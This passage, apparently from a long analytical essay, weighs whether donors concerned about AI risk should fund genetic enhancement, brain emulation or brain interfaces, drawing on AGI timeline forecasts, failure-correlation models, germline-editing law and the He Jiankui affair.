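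Other tools reduce the remaining work. *Probe-EM* (2026) cut the time people spend on corrections by a third. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) trained Google's tracing software partly on artificial neuron shapes, which reduced its errors by 4.4%. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years of expert work on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 a year, that would cost $360 million, a small fraction of the 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion.

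AI would reduce the time needed to map a brain by less than it would reduce the cost. E11 Bio (2024), which develops brain-mapping technology, estimated that mapping one mouse brain would take 5 years of imaging, 2 years of aligning and tracing the images, and 7 to 15 years of correction. If the stages ran one after another, they would take 14 to 22 years. If AI made correction instant, they would still take 7 years, so the project would be two or three times as fast. More microscopes could shorten the imaging but would add to the cost.

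In genetics, too, analysis is speeding up more than experiments. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 AI agents examined the effects of disrupting genes in mouse brains and compared them with the scientific literature. The researchers estimate that one person would need several months to a year for the same work. The agents produced ideas for experiments, including a possible link between cholesterol transport and the death of neurons. People still have to test these ideas in a laboratory.

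Some AI tools address problems closer to the bottleneck in genetic enhancement. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that a specialised model redesigned the proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times the usual level of the markers of this change. UC Irvine's *Deep Learning Designs DNA Switches That Turn Genes On In Mouse Embryos* (2026) describes short, AI-designed pieces of DNA that switched on genes in chosen parts of a mouse embryo's brain.

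Neither result gives a cultured cell the epigenetic marks of a sperm or an egg. Making eggs from stem cells is also unfinished. George Church's laboratory at Harvard got stem cells only about two-thirds of the way through meiosis, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*. AI may suggest better recipes for the remaining steps, but biologists will have to grow the cells to test them.

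Benson-Tilsen expects the stem-cell work to go faster than research on adult brains. Cell experiments give results fairly quickly, and animals can stand in for people. Testing an implant meant to improve human thinking requires human volunteers, who might take months or years to learn to use it. If he is right, AI will help genetics most during the research stage, and it will help interfaces less than we might expect for a technology that doesn't require waiting for children to grow up.

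The speed-up changes which grants are wasteful. Hiring thousands of people to correct a mouse brain map by hand would now be a mistake, for the reason Forethought gives about drug discovery. A smaller amount of hand correction still makes sense because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, it supplies training data for better software. Grants are also still worthwhile for work that takes a fixed time, such as following edited animals through their lives to check their health. Those studies would take just as long with later AI, so starting them now would produce results sooner.

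### The association with eugenics

Grants for genetic enhancement might also damage the reputation of AI safety. Many people see genetic selection for intelligence as a revival of eugenics, the attempt to improve populations by controlling who has children. Eugenic ideas led to forced sterilisation in the United States and to atrocities in Nazi Germany.

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's EA Forum post called for the effective altruism movement to condemn eugenics loudly. The commenter argued that reopening the subject, even without any mention of race, endangers the movement's credibility in global health, undermines its work in poor countries and drives away people from groups that eugenicists persecuted. People who work on AI risk have already faced accusations of eugenics. *Most people endorse some form of eugenics* was partly a response to such charges against Bostrom and the wider movement.

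A small loss of reputation could outweigh a small grant. If a grant had a 10% chance of causing a scandal that made this year's $1.85 billion of safety spending 2% less effective, the expected loss would be $3.7 million. That is more than the $3 million in the table, though both percentages are guesses.

Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics means someone in power deciding which traits are good, while reprogenetics would leave the choice to parents. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have or not have children, and avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests an official idea of a better person. He also thinks the subject is less taboo than effective altruists fear. He estimates that the public splits very roughly 45 to 55 on preventing disease and 30 to 70 on raising intelligence, presumably with supporters listed first.

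Another commenter answered that inventors don't control how societies use a technology, and that groups that believe others are genetically inferior tend to mistreat them. Benson-Tilsen responds by judging the whole plan, including cheap access and rules against pressuring parents. That is reasonable for a movement large enough to carry out all of it, but a donor who funds one laboratory gets the technology with no guarantee of the rules.

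These replies are better evidence that genetic enhancement could be ethical than that supporting it would be harmless to the safety field. Outsiders will judge from headlines, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that a newcomer might not be able to tell his position from eugenics. Zucco thought enhancement would be easier to defend as a secondary strategy than as a top priority. That seems right, and it favours modest grants over a public campaign. One more grant may do little additional damage, since SFF has already opened a public round for enhancement.

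A donor could reduce the risk further by supporting research that is worth doing to prevent disease. Hiding the AI motive would be a mistake, because a scandal about secret aims would be worse than one about stated aims. Benson-Tilsen recommends being open about it. The objection applies much less to brain interfaces and emulation, which don't involve choosing anyone's children, so by itself it is a reason to avoid only genetic enhancement.

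## Whether any route could finish before advanced AI

Much of the case for funding none of the three routes depends on whether AGI will arrive before they could finish. Forecasts of the time until AGI became much shorter during 2026, but forecasters disagree by decades. A route that takes thirty years could still be useful if AGI takes forty.

### When AGI might arrive

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to skilled people, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, time horizons would grow almost sixfold during a pregnancy and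 tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, models would complete tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028, and tasks as long as a forty-year career by spring 2030.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at this pace.

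In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the early part of the trend overstates AI progress. In data on 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so models could cross that range with little improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily each time task length doubles. Today's models are far above 30 minutes, so the finding casts more doubt on older progress than on recent progress.

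Success on test tasks may not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation for September 2026 put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold when Naam matched the models on both measures.

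Even a 177-fold gap would close in fewer than eight doublings, or about 27 months at METR's pace, so the gap alone wouldn't give the slow routes enough time. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay could be many years instead of two. Four months of data from one company is too little to rely on, but it is the best recent evidence for longer timelines.

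METR also tested AI models' judgement, and they did less well. Its staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for the human-first plan because Benson-Tilsen expects alignment to depend on philosophical work. AI might speed up research into more powerful AI, where results are often easy to check, well before it helps much with the philosophy. The world would then still need better human thinkers but have less time to produce them.

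The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose for research over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

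These forecasters have shortened their timelines quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI soonest, then put a 50% chance on a superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

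The main reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project's own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. That is a reason to change the model, but also to question the estimate. A donor should take 2027 seriously but not treat it as settled.

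Other forecasters expect AGI later or are less sure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from 2026, gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts this forecast with October's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP's forecast is much more useful because it defines what it predicts, but the panel answered before METR's autumn reports and might give an earlier date now.

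### Benson-Tilsen's longer timelines

In July 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave much later estimates, with a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years, a 40% to 45% chance in the 45 years after that, and a median of about 2075. He described the numbers as little more than guesses. They follow from his view that AGI needs several deep ideas about intelligence, many of which depend on earlier ones. Buying more chips and hiring more engineers doesn't greatly increase the number of people producing such ideas, and those people can't work on an idea until they have the ones it depends on.

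Benson-Tilsen defended a similar view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Benson-Tilsen argued that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, while Demski gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Benson-Tilsen's main evidence was that language models needed far more data than people do and performed poorly on truly new problems, whereas a person with all the information in a language model could do much more with it.

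Demski agreed about those weaknesses but expected companies to overcome them. AI companies had already changed their training methods twice, first by using human ratings and then by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and each change had raised the limit on what models could learn. When a method fails, they can try another. AI could also take over AI research before it matches people at everything, and then help to remove its remaining weaknesses. But Demski admitted that his estimate depended on whom he had talked to last, ranging from decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen to years after talking to Kokotajlo.

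Events since then favour Demski. One of his examples of the models' weakness was that their proofs of new theorems contained basic logical errors. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also notes that AI still struggles to run a business. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so Benson-Tilsen could still be right about kinds of thinking that are harder to check. But a 3% to 10% chance by the mid-2030s now looks too low.

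A donor to a slow route should care less about the median forecast for advanced AI than about the chance that it arrives after the route would finish. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2030, but he gave a more than 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

### How long each route needs

The table breaks each route into steps, assuming that serious work starts in 2027 with enough money and that no step fails. Few of the numbers come from published estimates, and the low-end assumptions are meant to be generous.

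| Route | Step | Years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Develop the method and test it in animals | 5–10 | Benson-Tilsen's guess |
| | Fertility treatment and pregnancy | 1 | Biology |
| | Growing up and training | 20 | Biology |
| Emulation | Scan and trace a mouse brain | 7–14 | E11 Bio's stages, with AI doing much of the correction |
| | Model how its neurons learn, and test the result | 5–15 | Assumption |
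| | Scan and trace a human brain | 7–14 | Assumption, with far more equipment |
| | Test and correct the human emulation | 2–5 | Assumption |
| Interface with a million connections | Develop the device | 10–34 | Assumption at the low end, past growth at the high end |
| | Trials in patients, then in healthy volunteers | 5–10 | Assumption |
| | Researchers adopt it and learn to use it | 1–3 | Assumption |

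Genetic enhancement would then produce adults ready to work between 2053 and 2058. If growing up and training took 15 to 25 years, the range would widen to 2048–2063. Emulation would finish between 2048 and 2075, and the large interface between 2043 and 2074.

Most of the lead time for genetic enhancement is spent waiting for children to grow up, so a donor can predict the total better than for the other routes but can influence only the first 5 to 10 years. Observing a moderately enhanced generation first, even for ten years, would delay strongly enhanced adults until the 2060s.

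Most of the uncertainty about emulation is in the modelling step, because nobody knows how long it will take to find the learning rules. Researchers could save some years by working on those rules while others scan the mouse brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if the work grows in proportion, scanning one in the same time would take about 1,200 times as many microscopes, or much faster ones.

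Older forecasts of emulation mostly agree that it is decades away. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives a median of 2064 from Anders Sandberg, a longtime emulation researcher, and a guess of "within a century" from the economist Robin Hanson. Both predate the recent jump in AI. Hanson still believed in 2024 that emulated people would arrive before other kinds of cheap AGI, but few researchers agreed. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more optimistic at about that time, giving a 48% chance of brain emulation by 2039. However, they had little reason to tie up money for fifteen years to correct a bad price, and several steps in the schedule above would have to overlap or take less time to meet that date.

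Interfaces have the most flexible lead time because much of it is engineering. A company that tried hard might develop the device in ten years instead of 34. Adoption would be easier than for most new technologies because only perhaps a few hundred alignment researchers would need to use the device. Those researchers would still have to accept brain surgery while healthy, and doctors would probably want years of data from patients before offering it to healthy people.

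A link between two people's brains might need only about 10,000 connections. If it took 3 to 5 years to develop, 4 to 7 years to test in trials and a year or two to learn to use, it would be ready between 2035 and 2041. This is by far the fastest option, though it might not help much with alignment.

None of these routes would deliver anything in time if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. If the LEAP median of 2050 is right, the first genetically enhanced adults would be ready a little after 2050, when AGI would be more likely than not to have arrived. On Benson-Tilsen's 2023 numbers, there is about a three in four chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2055.

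### What an earlier finish is worth

Even if a route probably finishes too late, bringing it forward may have some value. In the blog post *The benefit of intervening sooner*, Benson-Tilsen asks how much the risk of an AI catastrophe falls when a plan that would prevent it starts *n* years earlier. The earlier start helps only if the catastrophe would have happened between the earlier finishing date and the later one, because otherwise it doesn't change whether the plan finishes in time.

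Suppose the plan starts at time *s*₁ instead of *s*₂. Let *g*(*t*) be the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and let *F*(*y*) be the probability that the catastrophe has happened by time *y*. The reduction in risk is

∫ *g*(*t*) [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

The difference in brackets is the chance that the catastrophe happens during the gap if the plan takes *t* years, and the integral averages this chance over the possible values of *t*. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is roughly constant at *f* around the finishing date, the expression is approximately *f* × *n*.

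This applies the earlier formula for a route's value to a change in its lead time. It assumes that the plan works and that catastrophe is otherwise certain, so a donor has to multiply the answer by the chance that each is true. It also assumes that work on the plan doesn't affect when AI arrives. This last assumption is doubtful for emulation, where spillover could cancel the gain.

For a plan that finishes in the 47th year from now, *f* should be the chance, as estimated today, that the catastrophe happens in that year. For someone who expects a 5% chance of catastrophe in each year that hasn't already had one, *f* is only about 0.5%, because the catastrophe has probably happened long before the plan finishes. Setting *f* at 5% is an easy mistake, since 5% is the chance for that year only if the catastrophe hasn't happened earlier.

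Benson-Tilsen's 2023 numbers give a 40% to 45% chance of AGI over about 45 years. If AGI would cause a catastrophe, then *f*, the risk of catastrophe, is about 1% a year over that period. Having a working plan two years sooner would then cut the risk by about two percentage points.

Someone who accepts the 2026 forecasts might put only 5% of the risk in the 25 years after 2040. Then *f* is 0.05 ÷ 25, or 0.2% a year, and the same two years are worth 0.4 percentage points. The shorter timeline cuts the benefit to a fifth.

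| Years gained | Chance the plan works | Risk cut if *f* is 1% | Risk cut if *f* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 points | 0.08 points |
| 10 | 100% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points |

If *f* is 1%, Benson-Tilsen's guess of a one-point cut for a ten-year speed-up fits a plan with a 10% chance of working. If *f* is 0.2%, the plan would need a 50% chance of working to produce the same expected cut, which is hard to believe of any of the three routes. A donor who accepted the shorter timeline but kept the 10% chance would expect a cut of 0.2 points.

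In a more detailed model from the blog post, enhanced people take 20 years to grow up after the method is invented. They then solve alignment in ten consecutive stages of research averaging two years each, so the whole plan takes an average of 40 years from the invention. At a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, inventing the method in 10 years instead of 15 cuts the risk by 1.8 percentage points, and inventing it in 5 years instead of 10 cuts it by 2.3.

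The post considers yearly chances of 3% and 5%, and the next table adds 10%. The last column leaves out the 20-year wait, which a method that worked on adults would not require.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Solved in time, method ready in 15 years | Solved in time, method ready in 10 years | Gain from the five years | Solved in time, adult method ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19% | 22% | 3.1 points | 41% |
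| 5% | 6% | 8% | 1.8 points | 23% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3 points | 5% |

If the danger is 10% a year, the genetic plan is close to worthless, even if somebody invents the method in ten years. Speeding up a slow plan helps most when the danger is moderate and spread over the decades in which the plan would finish. At 1% a year, the gain from extra speed is 3.0 points, slightly less than at 3%, because the plan has a good chance of finishing in time anyway.

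The post calls its model arguably optimistic because it assumes enhanced people are very likely to solve alignment within 50 years. A constant yearly chance also doesn't match the view of many forecasters, who now expect a few very dangerous years and then, if nothing happens, a long period in which AGI might require an idea nobody has had. On that view, the slow routes are valuable mostly because present methods might stall, and a single estimate of the yearly danger can easily hide that possibility.

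Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2023 that, if alignment is too hard for ordinary people but not for enhanced ones, having enhanced people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Either change gives enhanced people one more year to work before the catastrophe. Delaying AGI would also give everyone else working on alignment another year, and it would help every route at once.

### Whether donors should plan for late AGI

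People who expect AGI soon sometimes argue that a donor should concentrate on short timelines even if longer ones are just as likely. They reason that fewer people have prepared for an early AGI and that it would probably be more dangerous, so each dollar might do more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, challenges this. It defines leverage as the good a strategy does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. A donor should multiply that by the timeline's probability.

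The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. More time lets people who worry about AI raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. A donor would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028, because new organisations take time to build.

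Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Two researchers separately guessed how good that future would be if AGI arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated the 2035 scenario best, about 30% to 50% better than 2027 and 55% to 90% better than 2045. A very early AGI makes it more likely that a tiny group seizes power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. By their guesses, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

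Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that standard, and should focus on short timelines. It is less convinced that funders can, and advises them to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Forethought admits that it might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so its exact percentages deserve little weight. Its point about how quickly people can spend money well is more persuasive.

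This helps the slow routes less than it first appears to. A donor who accepts the advice would look for projects that pay off within about nine years. If genetic enhancement started in 2027, the oldest children would be toddlers at best by then. Even in the 2045 scenario, they would be only about twelve. Only a brain link between two people could plausibly be ready by 2035, and only if everything went well.

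A donor can still apply Forethought's method to later dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving around 2035 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2055. To be worth as much as a dollar spent on other work for the 2035 case, a dollar spent on genetics would have to cut the risk four times as much in the post-2055 case. If the future is also worth only about half to two-thirds as much in the later case, as the guesses for 2045 suggest, the genetics dollar would have to cut the risk six to eight times as much.

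That standard is high but might be met, because so few people work on the bottleneck in genetic enhancement. The main reason for doubt is that by the 2050s many other people will have worked on AI safety for decades. If the growth that Forethought describes lasted from 2027 to 2045, the AI safety community would be 6 to 55 times its present size, and governments would probably be spending much more too. Enhanced people would add a lot only if alignment were still too hard for ordinary researchers. Benson-Tilsen expects it will be, so the dispute is partly about how hard alignment is, as well as about dates.

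Forethought finds that work on improving the future people get if they avoid a takeover has the most leverage when AGI arrives late. Enhanced people might be good at this work, which adds some value to genetic enhancement after 2055.

Forethought also points out that postponing work aimed at long timelines sometimes has a downside. A donor might spend on alignment now and turn to genetics only if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032. That would avoid wasting money on genetics if AGI comes early, but if it doesn't, the enhanced adults would be ready around 2060 instead of 2055. If the plan has a 20% chance of working, the five-year delay would mean about 0.2 percentage points less risk reduction when *f* is 0.2%, and one point less when *f* is 1%.

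## Whether the routes would fail together

The case for spreading money treated the failures of the three routes as independent. Early AGI is a reason to doubt this, because it would make all three fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route has a 10% chance of arriving in time. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Suppose instead that AGI has an 80% chance of coming too early for all three, and that each route has an independent 50% chance otherwise. Each route still has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one arrives falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%.

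| Routes funded | Chance of a success if failures are independent | Chance if early AGI can defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 15% |
| Three | 27% | 17.5% |

Adding more routes cannot raise the last column above 20%, because in the other 80% of cases nothing arrives in time. Ten such routes would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success if they failed independently, but just under 20% here.

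A greater risk of early AGI reduces the value of every route by the same proportion. If the risk rose from 80% to 90%, every figure in the last column would halve. A donor might then move money from enhancement to alignment research or policy, but would have no new reason to move it from genetics to interfaces. The exception is if AGI arrives late enough for one route but too early for another. For example, AGI in 2045 would come before any genetically enhanced adults, but perhaps not before a link between two people's brains.

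Other causes affect the routes less evenly. In his Manifund application for a genomics project, Benson-Tilsen lists several ways the project could fail, including early AGI, technology that proves infeasible, too little money and hostile regulation. The table adds two causes and compares their effects on the three routes.

| Cause of failure | Genetics | Emulation | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
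| AGI arrives early | Stops it | Stops it | Stops them |
| Brain science is harder than hoped | Little effect | Stops it | Probably stops them |
| Bans or public revulsion | Could stop it | Little effect so far | Little effect so far |
| A few donors withdraw | Severe | Severe for work beyond mapping | Milder, because medical companies also pay |
| Greater intelligence doesn't help with alignment | Removes most of the benefit | Removes much of the benefit | Removes most of the benefit |

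### The risk that emulation and interfaces share

Brain emulation and brain interfaces could both fail because brains are too hard to understand. The slow progress in understanding the roundworm's nervous system suggests that they may be. Emulation can't work unless we know the rules by which neurons learn. An interface might work without that knowledge, but if the neurons didn't adapt to the implanted wires, the designers would need much of it to find out why.

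Genetic enhancement of embryos mostly avoids this problem because it only requires ranking genomes. Editing adult brains is an intermediate case. Editors would have to know which variants act only in childhood, which parts of the brain to reach and which changes might cause mental illness.

The earlier example can include this second cause. Consider only the 20% of cases in which AGI comes late. Suppose that brain science turns out to be manageable in five of every eight such cases, that each brain technology then has an 80% chance, and that both fail in the other three. Each still has a 50% chance overall (⅝ × 80%), as before, and genetics has its own independent 50% chance. After allowing for early AGI, the results are:

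| Routes funded | Chance of a success |
|---|---|
| Emulation and interfaces | 12% |
| Genetics and either brain technology | 15% |
| All three | 16% |

A donor who can afford two routes should therefore pair genetics with one brain technology, even if genetics were considerably less promising than the other two routes. The chance that genetics succeeds in the late-AGI cases would have to fall from 50% to 20% before funding both brain technologies became equally good.

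Shared risks also matter to a small donor who funds only one route, because their gift adds to what others have already funded. If companies are pursuing interfaces with the odds above, adding genetics raises the chance that at least one route succeeds from 10% to 15%, while adding emulation raises it only to 12%. This assumes that each route receives enough money to have its stated chance. One small gift would not provide that much, but the comparison still shows where extra money would duplicate an existing bet.

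### Germline law

Genetic enhancement has a legal problem that the brain technologies don't. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed it and 70 had clear policies against it. Eleven, including the United States, the UK and China, allowed researchers to edit embryos that would not be implanted. In July 2026, Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

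The American prohibition is a condition that Congress attaches to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear experimental treatments before anyone tests them on people. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in a House spending bill for fiscal 2027, which passed in June. This version bars the FDA from using its funds to receive an application for research that involves deliberately creating or modifying a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change, and it prevents any such application from taking effect.

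The American ban is easier to remove than the British one because it is a condition in an annual spending bill and lapses unless Congress renews it. It dates from fiscal 2016, and in May 2019 a House subcommittee approved a draft without it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that the full committee restored it by voice vote less than two weeks later. In August 2025, NPR reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the rules, given its support for deregulation and fertility treatment. The 2026 House bill suggests that legislators have not moved to do so.

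In the UK the prohibition is part of the main law on fertility treatment. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) state that clinics may place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman, which excludes any embryo with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. The egg must also come from a woman's ovaries. British clinics therefore couldn't use eggs grown from cultured cells, even unedited ones, so the law would block repeated rounds of selection as well as editing. The American wording is less clear about methods that reshuffle a person's DNA without editing it.

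British law may change first for eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, wants the government to start considering when clinics might use them, since some scientists expect viable ones in about seven years. Allowing clinics to treat infertility with them would remove one of the legal obstacles to using them to raise intelligence, though it wouldn't itself permit that use.

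These laws mostly prohibit births, while a donor's money would first pay for work on cells and animals. If that work takes 5 to 10 years from 2027, the project wouldn't face the prohibition until 2032 at the earliest. By then some country might allow a trial. Zou and colleagues note that South African guidelines issued in 2024 are more encouraging than those elsewhere. But if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, waiting ten years for permission would cut the value of the genetic route by about 40%.

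Law can also obstruct the laboratory stage. Researchers can grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and a genetics project might use them to check how its cells develop before risking a pregnancy. The Nuffield Council reports that research on these structures has effectively stopped in Australia because the law treats them as embryos. UK law requires researchers to stop growing a real embryo after 14 days at most, so they can't use one to look for problems that appear later. The UK's fertility regulator has recommended a longer limit.

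### What the He Jiankui affair changed

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered a gene called CCR5, hoping to protect the children from their father's HIV. A court later revealed a third edited baby. According to Scientific American, He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, then about $430,000.

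The scandal happened in the country that led the field. A reporter for MIT Technology Review found ten papers describing edited human embryos, eight of them Chinese. American researchers had also been looking for laboratories in China where they could do work that Congress had blocked in the United States.

He Jiankui's experiment broke existing Chinese rules, but the Library of Congress (2018) found that the 2003 ethics guidelines carried no penalties and that criminal law had no specific offence of creating gene-edited babies. The table shows how the penalties grew.

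| Chinese rule | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|
| Fertility clinic rules in force in 2018 | 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for the clinic, with possible administrative punishment for staff |
| Criminal law in force since March 2021 | Seven years in prison for illegally implanting an edited embryo |
| Clinical research regulation in force since May 2026 | 10 million yuan for the institution, or 20 times its illegal gains if those reach a million yuan, and lifetime research bans for staff |

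The prison term comes from China Daily, and the latest fines come from the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), issued by China's State Council. Between the two, in July 2024, the science ministry published a guideline in which it called any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed", as Caixin reported in *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024). Zou and colleagues still find the guideline friendlier to innovation than earlier policy, because it describes conditions, including proof of safety and a broad social consensus, under which the government might one day consider trials.

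The affair clearly changed Chinese law. In *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology*, Li calls it a turning point in how the country's criminal law treats gene editing. Its effect on the science is harder to measure. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who was studying how to repair defective genes in embryos in Oregon, said new restrictions would probably set the field back "for decades", according to the Daily Herald. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman predicted in Nature's *The CRISPR-baby scandal* that a firm response could help the field by encouraging countries to cooperate on research and oversight.

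Neither prediction has proved quite right. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* calls the scandal a major cause of today's hesitancy about heritable editing, and eight years after the scandal, clinics in the countries that led the research still can't legally try it. But the American and British prohibitions predate the scandal, so it can't explain the whole delay. Scientists also kept improving the editing tools, despite an informal moratorium on using them in human embryos. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research changed its classification of heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

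Private investors came back about seven years after the scandal. Undark (2026) names three startups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics now wants society to reconsider the ban for disease-causing genes. That is much less than a project to raise intelligence would need. The scandal seems to have slowed births from edited embryos far more than laboratory research, and a second one could come just as a donor's project was ready for its first pregnancy.

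A careful donor can't do much to prevent a scandal like the one over gene-edited babies, because the person responsible may be a stranger. He Jiankui acted outside the mainstream of the field, and the new criminal penalties apply to everyone. Funding a brain technology as well reduces this risk, since a ban on edited embryos would leave it legal. Neuralink gave its first patient an implant about five years after the scandal.

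Dividing the money between routes gives incomplete protection, because the same rules can affect more than one of them. China's 2026 regulation covers new medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules, so it would probably apply to both adult gene editing and interfaces that use light to read genetically modified neurons. Such projects would need convincing laboratory and animal evidence, a top-grade hospital, an ethics review and registration with the health ministry. These requirements are burdensome but don't amount to a ban, and they show how rules that follow a scandal can affect neighbouring technologies. A general backlash against "enhancing" people could affect even more of them.

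### Dependence on a few donors

Each route could also stall because a few rich people changed their minds. Preventive has raised almost $30 million from private sources, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, and KQED names Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong and the family office of OpenAI's Sam Altman as backers. Small organisations also depend on a few employees. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict", and Tie then started Origin Genomics.

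Money for strong amplification is scarcer. When Benson-Tilsen applied for funding on Manifund, he reported that his project had raised nothing and that he was living on his savings. He also said that there may be little philanthropic money to find, and that commercial projects may not be able to reach the goal without it.

Governments are unlikely to fill the funding gap for genetic enhancement. Zou and colleagues explain that American law forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos, and that China's main science fund won't pay for heritable editing. Funding for interfaces is more secure because companies can sell them to paralysed patients. Google and other large institutions also support brain mapping, although they may not go on to pay for emulating a person.

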